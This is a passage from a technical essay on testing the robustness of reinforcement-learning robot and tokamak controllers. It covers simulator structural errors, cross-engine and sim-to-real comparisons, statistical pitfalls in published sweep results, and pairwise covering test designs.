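The ramp reaches 0.8 only at the end of a full episode, so it should be easier than the fixed test unless the change itself makes control harder. Chen and colleagues combine the three tests and two others (random pushes and noise in the robot's state) into one score for changes in dynamics. SAC with domain randomization had the highest score among the online methods, although its training kept gravity, morphology and motor gear fixed within each episode. This suggests training on fixed values can help with slow changes too, but the combined score does not show how much each test contributed.

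Mráz and Biedenkapp examine the opposite case, changing the plant during training and testing on fixed values. They trained cart-pole policies with a pole whose length changed within the episode, for example as a sine wave, a random walk or a series of jumps. Among policies that could not observe the length, those trained with the best schedule scored 463, compared with 410 for those trained with a fixed length in each episode. The gain is probably somewhat overstated, because 463 is the best result from a search over many schedules. The result also does not show how the policies would perform if the pole changed length during the test.

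To measure the effect of speed, a tester can move a parameter between the same two limits with several different periods. If no episode ends early and the speed of change does not matter, the return should be about the same for every period. Testing a single slow oscillation is not enough. In the two-quantity example, a sine wave that moves p across its full range and back changes p by less than 1/19 per step if its period is at least 60 steps, so the loop would pass at Chen and colleagues' period of 500. But the loop fails with a period of two steps, when p can alternate between 0 and 1.

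## What does testing in a second simulator add?

All the tests so far change parameters in one simulator, either between runs or during a run, but leave the equations it uses to compute motion unchanged. If those equations are wrong, a controller can pass at every parameter value and still fail on the real machine.

### Wrong numbers and wrong equations

The simulator computes the next state as x(t+1) = f(x(t), a(t); θ), where x is the state, a is the action and θ is the set of dynamics parameters. The real machine follows x(t+1) = g(x(t), a(t)). The simulator has a parameter error if some value of θ makes f equal to g but the tester is using a different one, and a structural error if no value of θ makes them equal. A sweep or grid test varies only θ, so it never includes a structurally different machine, however finely the values are spaced.

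Structural errors can come from the contact solver (which computes the forces between touching bodies), the integrator (which advances the motion by one time step), the motor model, or physics that the simulator leaves out. The integrator is the easiest to check by hand. A mass on a frictionless spring follows x″ = −ω²x and swings forever with the same width. The explicit Euler method advances the position x and velocity v by a time step h, using the values from the start of the step:

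x(n+1) = x(n) + h·v(n),  v(n+1) = v(n) − hω²·x(n).

Substituting these into ω²x² + v², which should stay constant, shows that it grows by a factor of 1 + ω²h² per step. With ω = 10 radians per second and h = 0.01 seconds, the factor is 1.01, and the swing becomes 145 times wider in ten seconds. The implicit Euler method, which uses the values from the end of the step, makes the swing 145 times narrower in the same time. Both programs have the correct mass and spring constant, and changing these values would not remove the error, because the factor differs from 1 for every ω above zero.

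A tester could hide the error by adding damping to the simulated spring. With a damping rate of c = 1 per second, the explicit method keeps the size of the swing constant at ω = 10, as in reality. But a spring four times as stiff doubles ω, and with the same damping the simulated swing then grows by about 1.5 per cent per step. Fitting a parameter to one motion can therefore hide a structural error that reappears in another.

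Whether an error is structural also depends on the simulator. If a simulator leaves out the delay in the earlier gain-and-delay loop, sweeping the gain reveals no failure, even though the real loop becomes unstable when the gain is large enough. Adding an action buffer to the simulator makes the delay a parameter that can be swept.

A held-out simulator, used only for testing, replaces many equations at once, including some the tester never thought to question. But it is only one alternative model. If both simulators treat a robot's links as perfectly rigid, both can be wrong in the same way about a robot whose links bend. A policy that fails in the second simulator relies on something that differs between the two, but the tester still has to find out which simulator is closer to the real machine.

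### A ball on a plate in two physics engines

In *Domain Randomization for Simulation-Based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment*, Muratore, Treede and colleagues (2018) trained policies to balance a ball on a plate held by a simulated robot arm. They trained policies in two physics engines, Vortex and Bullet, and tested each policy in both. They matched the settings as closely as they could, but the engines model contact differently, especially friction. Only Vortex lets the user define contact properties for specific pairs of materials. Each engine also has its own numerical damping, which they left unchanged.

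The paper that introduced SPOTA, a method that uses domain randomization, compared average returns over 180 runs from the same set of starting positions. The learned policies did worse in the engine they had not trained in. Returns fell more for TRPO, which trained on a single set of parameter values, than for SPOTA. A linear-quadratic regulator did well in both engines. Its gains come from simplified equations for the ball and plate, so they were not tuned to the quirks of either engine.

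Part of this loss may come from a parameter error. With identical parameter values, Bullet seemed to have less friction than Vortex, so the same friction coefficient can describe different surfaces in the two engines. In grid tests within Vortex, Muratore and colleagues also found that very slippery surfaces combined with a long delay were a common cause of complete failure. Lower friction alone could therefore have moved a policy towards a failure that testers can find with one engine. A tester could adjust Bullet's friction until an uncontrolled ball rolls as it does in Vortex, then repeat the comparison. Any remaining loss would be better evidence of a structural difference between the engines.

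SPOTA also estimates how far a policy's return on other randomized plants would fall below that of policies optimised for those plants. Training stops when this gap is below a chosen limit with roughly 95 per cent confidence. The estimate requires all the plants to come from the same distribution, and Muratore and colleagues note that switching engines violates this requirement. The 95 per cent confidence therefore applies to errors in the randomized parameters, but not to the effects of a different contact solver.

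They did not test the policies on a real ball and plate, so we don't know whether the results in Bullet would have predicted the real result. Muratore (2019) later reported that policies trained entirely in a randomized simulator worked on two real systems without further training. This supports the training method but does not show that a test in another engine predicts success on hardware.

The result also depends on which engine is used for training and which for testing. *A Review of Nine Physics Engines for Reinforcement Learning Research* (2024) cites an earlier comparison in which policies trained in MuJoCo transferred to other engines better than those trained in PyBullet or ODE. The PyBullet policies did not transfer at all. A poor result in a second engine may therefore be due as much to the training engine as to the learning algorithm.

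### From Isaac Gym to MuJoCo to a real robot

Developers of walking robots often test policies in a second simulator before running them on hardware. *Humanoid-Gym* (Gu, Wang and Chen, 2024) trains policies in Isaac Gym, which simulates thousands of robots in parallel on a graphics processor but is less accurate than MuJoCo. Training randomizes friction between 0.1 and 2.0 and delay between 0 and 10 milliseconds, as well as payload and motor strength. The policy then has to walk on flat and uneven ground in MuJoCo before it runs on two real humanoids, 1.2 and 1.65 metres tall.

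The researchers first calibrated MuJoCo against the real robot. They made a leg follow a sine wave in both, and the joints moved almost identically. They also plotted the motion of one knee and one ankle during five seconds of walking, and MuJoCo's curves looked closer to the real robot's than Isaac Gym's did.

The policies walked both in MuJoCo and on the real robots. This is weak evidence that MuJoCo can predict failures, because a simulator in which every policy walks would have given the same result. Gu, Wang and Chen give no success rates, and they do not report running a policy on hardware after it failed in MuJoCo. Testing a few rejected policies on a robot held by a safety harness would show whether they fail there too.

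Calibration makes MuJoCo a better model but less independent of the hardware it is meant to predict. As with the damped spring, MuJoCo can match the robot on a leg swing and steady walking and still differ when a foot slips or lands hard. Gu, Wang and Chen suggest that researchers without a robot could use MuJoCo to check their policies. That would work best if someone had already calibrated the simulator for the same type of robot.

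*H2-COMPACT* (2025) follows the same sequence for a Unitree G1 humanoid that carries objects together with a person. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) describes a more specific structural difference involving the robot's closed kinematic loops, in which linked parts form a ring and cannot move independently. The MuJoCo model includes these loops in full and converts the policy's commands for a reduced set of joints into targets for all the joints. A policy first learns in IsaacLab, the successor to Isaac Gym, and a new policy then learns in MuJoCo to imitate it. MuJoCo is therefore no longer a held-out simulator for the new policy, so the real robot is the independent test.

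### How well do simulated scores match hardware results?

Measuring how well a simulator predicts real performance requires running the same policies, including poor ones, in the simulator and on the real robot. Most recent comparisons use robot arms or humanoids that handle objects, with policies that learned from demonstrations and work from camera images. Some of the mismatch between simulated and real results is therefore visual, so these comparisons are only a rough guide for a walking or balancing controller trained by reinforcement learning.

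*Zero-HLM* (2026) compares two humanoid policies on one task. The policy trained on real data succeeded in 40 per cent of real runs and 31 per cent of simulated ones. The policy trained on simulated data succeeded in 35 per cent of real runs and 39 per cent of simulated ones. The simulated rates were only 9 and 4 points off, but the order of the two policies was reversed. The real difference of 5 points is uncertain, since even with 100 real runs per policy its standard error would be about 7 points.

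Other studies report high correlations between simulated and real results. *RoboWorld* (2026), which uses a neural network as the simulator, obtained a Pearson correlation of 0.989 with a real-robot leaderboard for eight policies. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports 0.91 over three tasks. The Pearson correlation measures how closely simulated and real scores follow a straight line, so a simulator that halved every real success rate would still have a perfect correlation of 1. The correlation also tends to be higher when the policies range from very poor to very good, which makes them easier to rank. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), the correlation was strong on all four tasks, but on three of them policies tended to score slightly higher in the simulator than on the real robot.

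Simulators can differ greatly in how well their results predict real ones. *SimFoundry* (2026) evaluated the same policies in its own simulator and in another, PolaRiS, without adapting them to either. The average correlation with real results was more than 0.59 higher in its own simulator. Since a correlation cannot exceed 1, the average for PolaRiS must have been below 0.41. A policy's success in a second simulator therefore means little unless that simulator has predicted real results on similar tasks.

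A simulator can match reality on average but not on individual runs. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) explains that a real run and a simulated run from the same starting point can have quite different outcomes, so it averages 20 simulated runs from starting points within a 2-centimetre square around the real one. Small numbers of runs also make comparisons imprecise. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) used 16 to 27 episodes for each stage of training it tested, which gives a standard error of 10 to 13 percentage points at a success rate of 50 per cent. Its simulator still reproduced some large changes, such as one policy's success peaking after 5,000 training iterations and falling sharply by 7,000.

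Most of these results concern performance under matched conditions. To support a sweep, a simulator must also predict how much performance changes when the plant changes. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tests this, along with the usual comparisons of scores and rankings. For a walking robot, a tester could strap a 2-kilogram weight to the real machine, add the same mass in the simulator, and compare how much performance drops in each. A simulator calibrated only on the unloaded robot might predict its performance correctly but still give the wrong drop under load.

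### Learned control of tokamak plasmas

A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion device that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. The controller adjusts the currents in coils around the vessel to keep the plasma in the right place and shape. Vertically stretched plasmas are unstable, and losing control of one can damage the machine. Experiments are short and scarce, so a policy learns in a simulator and may get only one attempt at a given task on the real device.

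In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained policies in the FGE simulator and ran them on TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. The policies controlled all 19 coil circuits and produced several plasma shapes, including a "droplet" configuration with two separate plasmas in the vessel. These discharges tested a wide range of targets on a real machine, which is different from testing one target under a range of plasma properties.

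Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, used the same basic design. Their policy reads 92 measurements and sends new voltage commands 10,000 times per second. They trained it with noise in the sensors and power supplies, and varied three plasma properties: the electrical resistivity, the normalised pressure, and the safety factor at the centre, which describes how the magnetic field lines twist around the ring. They drew a random value for each property at the start of an episode and held it fixed until the end.

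They also raised the error allowed in FGE's solver from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴. This made training two to three times faster without significantly affecting control in the simulator. That check covers only one source of numerical error, whereas a discharge on TCV tests all of FGE's equations at once.

One comparison on TCV used three policies that had to hold a plasma in a fixed shape for one second. The third had trained with a reward that penalised small shape errors more strictly. The figures are root-mean-square errors in the plasma's boundary:

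| Policy | Error in FGE (cm) | Error on TCV (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier policy | 0.688 | 1.209 |
| Updated training | 0.350 | 0.698 |
| Updated training, stricter reward | 0.178 | 0.863 |

FGE correctly predicted that both newer policies would beat the earlier one, but ranked those two in the wrong order. The stricter reward halved the error in simulation but increased it by 24 per cent on TCV. Each policy was tested in only one discharge, so some of that difference could be due to chance.

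Tracey and colleagues suggest that resistivity may be the cause. During the discharge, resistivity was near the edge of the training range, and the error started low and grew over time, as one would expect if a small mismatch kept accumulating. That would be a parameter error. A sweep could test this explanation by running both policies in FGE with resistivity varied up to and beyond the edge of its training range, and checking whether the policy with the stricter reward loses accuracy faster. If it does not, a structural error becomes more likely. The paper's main text reports no sweep of resistivity, pressure or safety factor.

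It does report tests that resemble sweeps but change the target. Raising the requested plasma current by 10 kiloamperes lowered the reward in simulation from 98.5 to 94.7 out of 100, and moving the requested position down by 20 centimetres lowered it to 33.5. These tests measure how well a policy handles a task it did not train on, rather than its tolerance for errors in the plasma model.

Another experiment used a "snowflake" shape, which requires two points of zero poloidal magnetic field close together. The stricter reward cut the error in their positions from 3.46 to 0.27 centimetres in FGE, and from 3.66 to 1.74 centimetres on TCV, a much smaller improvement than in FGE. The more accurate policy also lost control of the plasma 0.58 seconds after taking over, when growing vertical oscillations ended the discharge. Its error was measured only up to that point, so it does not reflect the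 failure.

A later paper, *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025), uses a different simulator, NSFsim, to study DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. It varies the initial electron and ion temperatures, the effective ion charge (a measure of impurities), and the initial coil currents (by up to 100 amperes either way). The paper states that this variation defines the policy's "domain of robust applicability" and reports less precise control outside it. This specifies the uncertainty set more clearly than a general claim of robustness would, but it covers only errors that NSFsim can represent.

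In *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026) instead train for failed sensors by switching off a random 30 per cent of the magnetic sensors in each training episode. On a plasma shape not used in training, the mean error was 2.01 centimetres in NSFsim. They show only qualitatively that the controller tracks changing shapes on the real device, so the simulated error cannot be compared with a hardware error. A controller that tolerates missing sensors also may not tolerate a plasma that responds differently to the coils.

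A simulator can also be learned from data. *High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control in HL-3 Tokamak* (2024) trains a controller in such a model of the Chinese tokamak HL-3, and the team ran verification experiments on the machine. *Plasma Shape Control via Zero-shot Generative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses experimental data from HL-3. A learned model avoids some of the simplifications in hand-written equations, but it can be wrong where the recorded discharges contain little relevant data. It may also lack a separate setting for resistivity, which would make an ordinary sweep impossible. A physics-based simulator of the same tokamak would make a good held-out test, because it would probably share fewer assumptions with the learned model than two rigid-body engines share with each other.

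### What a successful discharge tests

A real discharge has no modelling error. If it succeeds, the policy coped with the resistivity, pressure, noise and delays that occurred, for that target and duration. The policy sends 10,000 commands per second on TCV, so it had to correct many small disturbances. But they all occurred in the same plasma, and the discharge does not show what would have happened at a higher resistivity or with a weaker power supply.

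One successful discharge is also weak evidence of how often the policy would fail under similar conditions. If discharges fail independently with the same probability, one success is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate as high as 95 per cent. It takes 59 successes in a row to bring this upper limit below 5 per cent.

Researchers test a simulator more strictly when they commit to a prediction before the discharge, because they can't then adjust the simulator to fit the result. *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV* (Wang, Pau and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach for the rampdown, the phase when operators end the discharge.

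Operators cannot set a plasma's resistivity as freely as they can in a simulator, but they can estimate it after a discharge and record where it fell within the training range. If they did this for every discharge, including the failures, the records would gradually show how performance depends on plasma conditions. Several properties would change from one discharge to the next, so the records would also include combinations that a sweep of one parameter at a time would miss.

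## How do sweep results come to claim more than was tested?

Even a careful sweep in an accurate simulator can lead to a claim broader than the test. Pinto and colleagues, for example, name five tasks in their abstract and describe RARL as robust to differences between training and test conditions. Their sweeps varied mass in four of those tasks and friction in three, and their grid test covered two of them.

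### The choice of parameters

These tests excluded the fifth task, the swimming robot, because mass and friction hardly affected it. This is reasonable for comparing methods, since a test that every policy passes cannot distinguish them, but it matters when estimating how much ordinary policies suffer from wrong parameters. TRPO was already robust to changes in mass and friction in one of the five tasks. If RARL's advantage averages g over the other four tasks and is zero for the swimmer, it averages only 0.8g over all five. The swimmer moves through a viscous fluid, so viscosity would have been an obvious parameter to vary instead.

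In *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026) test a method that leaves the trained policy unchanged and adds planning while the robot runs. At each step, the method uses a learned model to predict the results of different actions, shifts the predicted states slightly in the direction that looks worst, and picks an action that still does well. For Hopper, they varied the same two parameters, torso mass and friction, explaining that they followed Pinto and colleagues to avoid cherry-picking. That precedent doesn't cover their only other task, a reaching arm, for which they chose joint damping and motor gear themselves.

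A shared convention stops individual researchers from picking parameters that favour their method, but it can bias the whole field. Stanton, Fakoor and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Shifting Dynamics During Deployment*, also modelled their tests on those of Pinto and colleagues and varied body mass and friction. If researchers keep developing and publishing methods that do well on these two quantities, the literature will favour methods suited to them. None of the three papers tests delay, which reduced Hopper's score by about two thirds in Chen and colleagues' tests. A tester can avoid both kinds of bias by listing the machine's uncertain parameters before training and publishing a sweep for each, including those where the score barely changes.

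### Training on the tested parameters

Some methods train on the changes they are later tested on. In RobustRLlib, for example, the mildest tests on the walking and hopping robots lie at the edge of domain-randomized SAC's training range, whereas ordinary SAC trains only on the nominal plant. In the maze task, domain-randomized training varies friction from 0 to 7.5 newtons and the tests start at 10, so the policy has to extrapolate, but it has at least trained with varying friction.

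Chen and colleagues disclose this overlap in their tests of a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. Three of the five methods were trained with randomized dynamics, while PPO and RAMU-PPO were trained on the nominal robot. Of the 31 test conditions, two are nominal, six lie inside the randomized training range, 18 on its boundary and five beyond it. The performance score uses only the five beyond the range, which include a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.1 (the training range was 0.2 to 1.1) and links at 1.5 times nominal mass (0.7 to 1.3 in training).

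The safety score for the same robot is less strict. It measures how often the robot stays up for 20 seconds when its commands arrive 20 to 80 milliseconds late. The randomized methods used delays of 20 to 60 milliseconds in training, which covers most of the tested range.

Testing inside the training range is useful. It shows whether training achieved its aim, and if the real machine falls within that range, it measures the performance the machine's owner cares about. A claim about unfamiliar dynamics, however, needs tests outside the range. Separate averages for test points inside the range, at its boundary and outside it would let readers judge performance under both familiar and unfamiliar dynamics.

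### A strong base algorithm

A robustness method can also get credit for the algorithm it builds on. Chen and colleagues calculate two gains for each family of methods. One is the family's average score minus the average of all six standard algorithms. The other compares each method with its own base algorithm under the same conditions. The brackets give 95 per cent intervals:

| Family of robust methods | Gain over all standard algorithms | Gain over own base algorithm | Methods in the second comparison |
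|---|---|---|---|
| Online, changed learning rule | +9.5 (7.2 to 11.8) | +5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | 3 |
| Online, changed training plants | +9.6 (7.3 to 11.8) | +6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | 2 |
| Offline, changed learning rule | +2.9 (1.3 to 4.4) | +3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | 1 |
| Offline, changed data | +7.6 (4.2 to 11.1) | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | 1 |
| Offline, generative model | +9.8 (7.9 to 11.7) | +2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | 3 |

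The generative methods learn a model of the plant from recorded data and train on futures that the model generates. All three use the same base algorithm, IQL, so the two gains are easy to compare. Removing the robustness method leaves 7.3 of the 9.8 points. The interval for the other 2.5 points includes zero, so the data are compatible with both no benefit and a benefit of almost 5 points.

Some of the 7.3 points may reflect the choice of tasks rather than the quality of IQL. Of the six standard algorithms, two are online and four are offline. Both groups faced the same changes to the three walking and hopping robots, but their other three tasks differed. If the offline group's other tasks were easier to score well on, every offline method would score higher relative to the combined average.

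Even a comparison with the base algorithm can be unequal. ATLA and ATLA-SA, two of the online methods that change the learning rule, trained for about 5 million steps, but their base algorithm, PPO, trained for 2 million. ATLA-SA also has a memory, which the PPO baseline lacks. Chen and colleagues point out that the original ATLA paper used the same training lengths. That makes their result comparable with the original, but some of the 5.5-point gain may come from longer training. Running PPO for 5 million steps would show how much of it does.

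Herremans and colleagues isolate the effect of their method more directly by also testing a version that plans ahead but does not shift the predicted states. On Hopper, this version often added little robustness, so most of the benefit came from the shifts. On the reaching arm, planning alone made the policy considerably more robust. If they had compared the full method only with the original policy, all of that improvement would have seemed to come from the shifts.

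### Return or share retained

Suppose policy A's return falls from 5,000 to 3,300 when the robot becomes heavier, while policy B's falls from 4,000 to 3,200. A is the better choice for the heavier robot because its return is still higher. But A kept only 66 per cent of its nominal return and B kept 80 per cent, so there is better evidence that B's training method makes policies less sensitive to mass.

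This happens in published results too. In *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control*, You, Wang and Liu (2025) train policies to produce predictable sequences of actions. On six simulated robots, they compare their method, TERL, with RPC, an earlier method with a similar aim. To average over the robots, they divide each return by the return of the best method on that task. With strong noise on the commands, TERL scores 0.89 and RPC 0.56, and the paper describes TERL's score as 1.6 times as high.

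Most of this lead was there before the noise. TERL has the highest nominal return on all six tasks, so its nominal score is 1. The published returns give RPC a nominal score of about 0.62:

| Command noise of strength 0.3 | TERL | RPC |
|---|---|---|
| Score without noise | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Score with noise | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| Published share retained | 90.1% | 90.7% |

RPC kept slightly more of its return than TERL, and the gap between their scores narrowed from 0.38 to 0.33. TERL is the better controller under this noise, but this result is not evidence that it is less sensitive to noise than RPC. There is better evidence that TERL is less sensitive to changes in the robot's mass, since it kept a larger share of its return than RPC at all four tested values. But its lead was between 1.0 and 2.5 percentage points, and the paper gives no intervals for these shares.

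You and colleagues publish both kinds of score, so readers can make this comparison themselves. They also ran RPC with its original code and with a new version built on the same code as TERL. On a four-legged walking task, the original scored 598 and the new version 842. A paper that compared TERL only with the original code would have shown a much larger advantage for TERL.

### High performance with broken limits

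In the drawer-opening test described earlier, the domain-randomized policy succeeded as often as SPiDR-PPO but, unlike SPiDR-PPO, never stayed within the limit on joint strain. A sweep that recorded only success would have ranked the two policies equally.

The difference does not show that domain randomization makes policies unsafe. Chen and colleagues set the limit at a total cost of 20 per episode, and SPiDR-PPO trained with that limit. The other policy trained without one, so it had no incentive to spare the joints. Training it with the same limit would test randomization more fairly. The share of episodes within the limit also does not measure how far a policy exceeds it, because a cost of 21 counts the same as a cost of 200.

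On the humanoid, the two policies with the highest performance scores stayed up in only about a quarter of episodes with delayed commands. The performance score averages over changes in friction, mass and balance as well as delay, while the survival rate covers delay alone. The result shows that a policy can do well on average over several changes and still have a serious weakness to one of them. Testing whether a policy scores well while breaking a limit would require both measurements from the same episodes.

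### Tuning on the test sweep

A tester who tries many settings of a method and keeps the one with the best sweep result has used the test as part of training. Suppose ten settings are equally robust, and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s. The best score will be about 1.5s too high on average. With 50 settings, it will be about 2.2s too high.

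Stanton and colleagues had to choose such a setting when they trained SAC with an adversary that shifts the robot's next state by up to a limit ε. They compared limits by measuring the area under the same mass and friction curves that they used to present their results. The limit they used, about 0.007, worked well for three robots but brought no improvement for HalfCheetah or a humanoid. Using one value for all five robots leaves much less room for lucky choices than tuning it separately for each robot.

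They also suggest a way to choose ε without looking at any altered plant, by taking the largest value that does not noticeably lower the return on the nominal plant. For HalfCheetah and the humanoid, this would produce roughly the same policies as ordinary SAC. The rule would not always find the most robust setting, but the sweep would remain an independent test. Another option is to tune on one set of parameters, such as mass and friction, and publish results for others, such as delay and motor gear.

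Choosing among finished policies has a similar effect. Pinto and colleagues' published table of returns shows the best of 50 policies for each method. The comparison is fair because both methods had the same number of attempts, but the table does not show what a single training run would usually produce. RobustRLlib uses the final policy for every method except RFQI, which keeps its best policy from training. Chen and colleagues explain that this is RFQI's own procedure, but it may still give RFQI an advantage over methods whose final policy happens to be poor.

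### Too few training seeds

To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference Δ between two methods at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a tester needs about

n = 15.7·σ²/Δ²

training seeds for each method, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. *What Broke & Why* (2026) works through an example from the training of language models. With a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, a difference of 5 points takes 16 seeds per method, and a difference of 2 points takes 99. The same arithmetic applies to robots. With five seeds per method, as in RobustRLlib, a comparison on a single task can reliably detect only differences of about 1.8σ or more.

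*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, measured how quickly the uncertainty shrinks as seeds are added. It trained 20 seeds on each of eight tasks and calculated 95 per cent confidence intervals for smaller numbers of seeds. On average, the interval's half-width was about 90 per cent of the mean with two seeds, 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five. With three seeds, the order of the methods was still unclear. A small sample can also make a result look more certain than it is, because a few similar results produce a narrow interval even if other seeds would have given very different ones.

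Readers also need to know what the shaded band around a sweep curve means. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) explains that a standard deviation describes how much training runs differ, while a confidence interval describes the uncertainty of their mean. Stanton and colleagues plot one standard deviation over ten seeds, Herremans and colleagues plot 95 per cent intervals from five seeds, and You and colleagues plot 90 per cent intervals from 20. If the policies varied equally in all three studies, the bands would extend roughly 1.0σ, 0.9σ and 0.4σ to either side, so the narrowest band would not mean that the policies were more consistent. For robustness, the standard deviation is often more useful, because someone who trains one policy will get one draw from this spread, not the mean.

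If the same five policies produced every point on a curve, a lucky set of seeds would raise the whole curve. Its lying above another curve at all nine motor strengths would therefore not count as nine independent confirmations. Adding more parameter values does not solve this problem.

Large benchmarks also make many comparisons. Two equally good methods compared under 110 conditions would, on average, show five or six differences at the 5 per cent level by chance. Because the same policies face all the conditions, these false differences tend to occur together and look like a pattern. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends correcting confidence levels for the number of comparisons and using bootstrap intervals, which estimate uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed results. Chen and colleagues use bootstrap intervals and resample whole seeds, which correctly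 treats the policy as the unit of evidence. With five seeds, though, the bootstrap interval for one method on one task is typically about a third shorter than a standard t interval, so it understates the uncertainty.

### "Worst case" and the lowest tested return

Published "worst-case" scores, such as those in the comparison by Zouitine and colleagues, are usually the lowest return on a grid of tested parameter values, not over the whole uncertainty set. "Lowest mean return among 1,000 tested plants" would be a more accurate label.

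Averaging over seeds before taking the minimum can hide failures even at the tested points. Suppose five policies, one per seed, each earn 1,000 at nine of ten masses and nothing at the tenth, but each fails at a different mass. The average curve never falls below 800, although every policy fails completely at some mass. Averaging each policy's minimum instead gives zero. This second calculation is more relevant to someone who has to run a single policy, though noise in the episodes can make it too pessimistic.

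Some papers define robustness by the worst case and then measure something else. Chen and colleagues introduce robust reinforcement learning as the search for the policy with the highest worst-case return, but their benchmark ranks methods by average scores. Stanton and colleagues give a reason for preferring the area under the curve to the minimum. If the tested range includes a plant on which every method fails, all methods have the same minimum, but that plant adds almost nothing to any method's area. The area is therefore less sensitive to the choice of range. However, a policy can fail completely over a narrow part of it and lose very little of its score, so the area cannot replace the minimum in a claim about safety.

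Training against an adversary does not guarantee worst-case performance in practice either. Stanton and colleagues note that it would if it solved the underlying optimisation problem exactly. Neural-network training gives no assurance of an exact solution, and even an exact solution would guarantee performance only under changes that the adversary can produce. Herremans and colleagues similarly acknowledge that their planner's pessimistic predictions do not necessarily approach the true worst case, because the planner scores states by the value they would have on the nominal plant.

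### Weak baselines

If a policy trained against an adversary does better than one trained without disturbances, random disturbances might have had the same effect. Pinto and colleagues compared RARL only with ordinary TRPO, so we can't tell from their sweeps whether it mattered that the adversary learned where to push. Stanton and colleagues also trained a version of SAC with random noise in place of the adversary, and used the same amount of computation to tune each method. Their simple adversary improved robustness more consistently than the noise did, which is much better evidence for adversarial training than a comparison with plain SAC.

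Classical controllers need the same care. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025) compared learned and geometric controllers for a quadrotor with a fixed arm, whose tip had to follow a fast-moving target. Geometric controllers calculate their commands from the equations of motion. The team first worked out how to get the best performance from each type, and found that each difference in how researchers usually treat the two can lead to misleading conclusions.

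*How Tuning, Reference Preview, Actuator Modeling, and Fallback Policies Change Quadrotor Controller Comparisons* (2026) names four such differences in its title. With reference preview, a controller knows where the target will be in the near future. In its tuning comparison, the study tries 12 candidate settings for each method, with two trial episodes per setting, and takes three finalists to a further round. But a geometric controller that it adds for a later confirmation test uses fixed gains copied from PID, another classical controller, and lacks PID's integral term, which corrects persistent errors.

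In a mass sweep, the missing term would matter a great deal. The controller calculates its thrust from the nominal mass and corrects height errors with a gain of 4 per second squared. If the quadrotor is 20 per cent heavier than nominal, it settles where the correction supplies the missing thrust, at

0.2 × 9.81/4 = 0.49 metres

below its target. An integral term would remove this offset. A sweep could therefore make geometric control look fragile when the real cause is a missing component that engineers commonly add, just as windup protection was missing from the LQI controller on the underwater vehicle. A fair baseline should include the usual components and get the same tuning effort as the learned policy. If it does not, the result applies only to the particular controller tested.

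### Wording that a sweep supports

Many of these problems disappear when the claim names the comparison and the conditions:

| Broad claim | Claim that the test supports |
|---|---|
| RARL is robust to changes in dynamics. | RARL had a higher mean return than TRPO at the tested masses in four tasks, with all other parameters nominal. |
| Generative methods add 9.8 points of robustness. | Generative methods scored 2.5 points above IQL on average, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.3 to 4.9. |
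| TERL is 1.6 times as robust to command noise as RPC. | TERL scored 0.89 and RPC 0.56 with noise, compared with 1.00 and 0.62 without it. |
| The domain-randomized policy can open drawers under altered dynamics. | It opened the drawer in 99.6 per cent of test episodes, but exceeded the joint-limit budget in all of them. |

For a sweep of Hopper's motor gear, a full statement might read: "We trained five policies on the nominal robot and tested each for 20 episodes at eight motor strengths from 0.6 to 1.4 times nominal. We kept motor strength constant within each episode and all other parameters nominal. The lowest mean return was 2,100, at 0.6 times nominal, compared with 3,200 on the nominal robot. With the base algorithm, given the same tuning effort, mean return fell from 3,100 to 1,400." These returns are invented. A real report would add the spread between the five policies, the lowest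 return of any single policy, and how often the robot fell under each policy. If training had varied motor strength by 10 per cent, the researchers would also have to say that the tests at 0.9 and 1.1 were at the edge of the training range.

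## Which tests find failures that sweeps miss?

A tester can look for failures outside the sweeps by planning combinations of parameter values in advance or by using an optimiser to search for bad ones. Either method can produce a counterexample, a plant on which the policy fails. Random sampling can give an upper limit on the probability of failure. Analysis of a mathematical model can prove stability for a whole set of plants if the model is correct.

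### Designed combinations

Some of the failures described above need only two wrong parameters, such as a high mass and a weak motor. A pairwise covering design tests every combination of values for every pair of parameters at least once. If each of the six cart-pole parameters can be at the low or high end of its range, there are 15 pairs and 60 such combinations. Six runs cover all of them:

| Run | Cart mass | Pole mass | Pole length | Push force | Gravity | Delay |
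|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low | low | low | low | low | low |
| 2 | high | high | high | low | low | high |
| 3 | high | high | low | high | low | low |
| 4 | high | low | high | low | high | low |
| 5 | low | high | low | high | high | high |
| 6 | low | low | high | high | high | high |

Every parameter is low in run 1, which covers low-low for every pair. Each parameter is high in three of the other five runs, and no two parameters are high in the same three. Any two sets of three runs out of five overlap, so every pair of parameters is high together in at least one run. Because the two sets differ, each parameter is also high in some run where the other is low, which covers high-low and low-high. There are ten ways to choose three runs out of five, so six runs are enough for up to ten parameters. Twenty parameters need only eight runs, compared with over a million for testing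 every corner.

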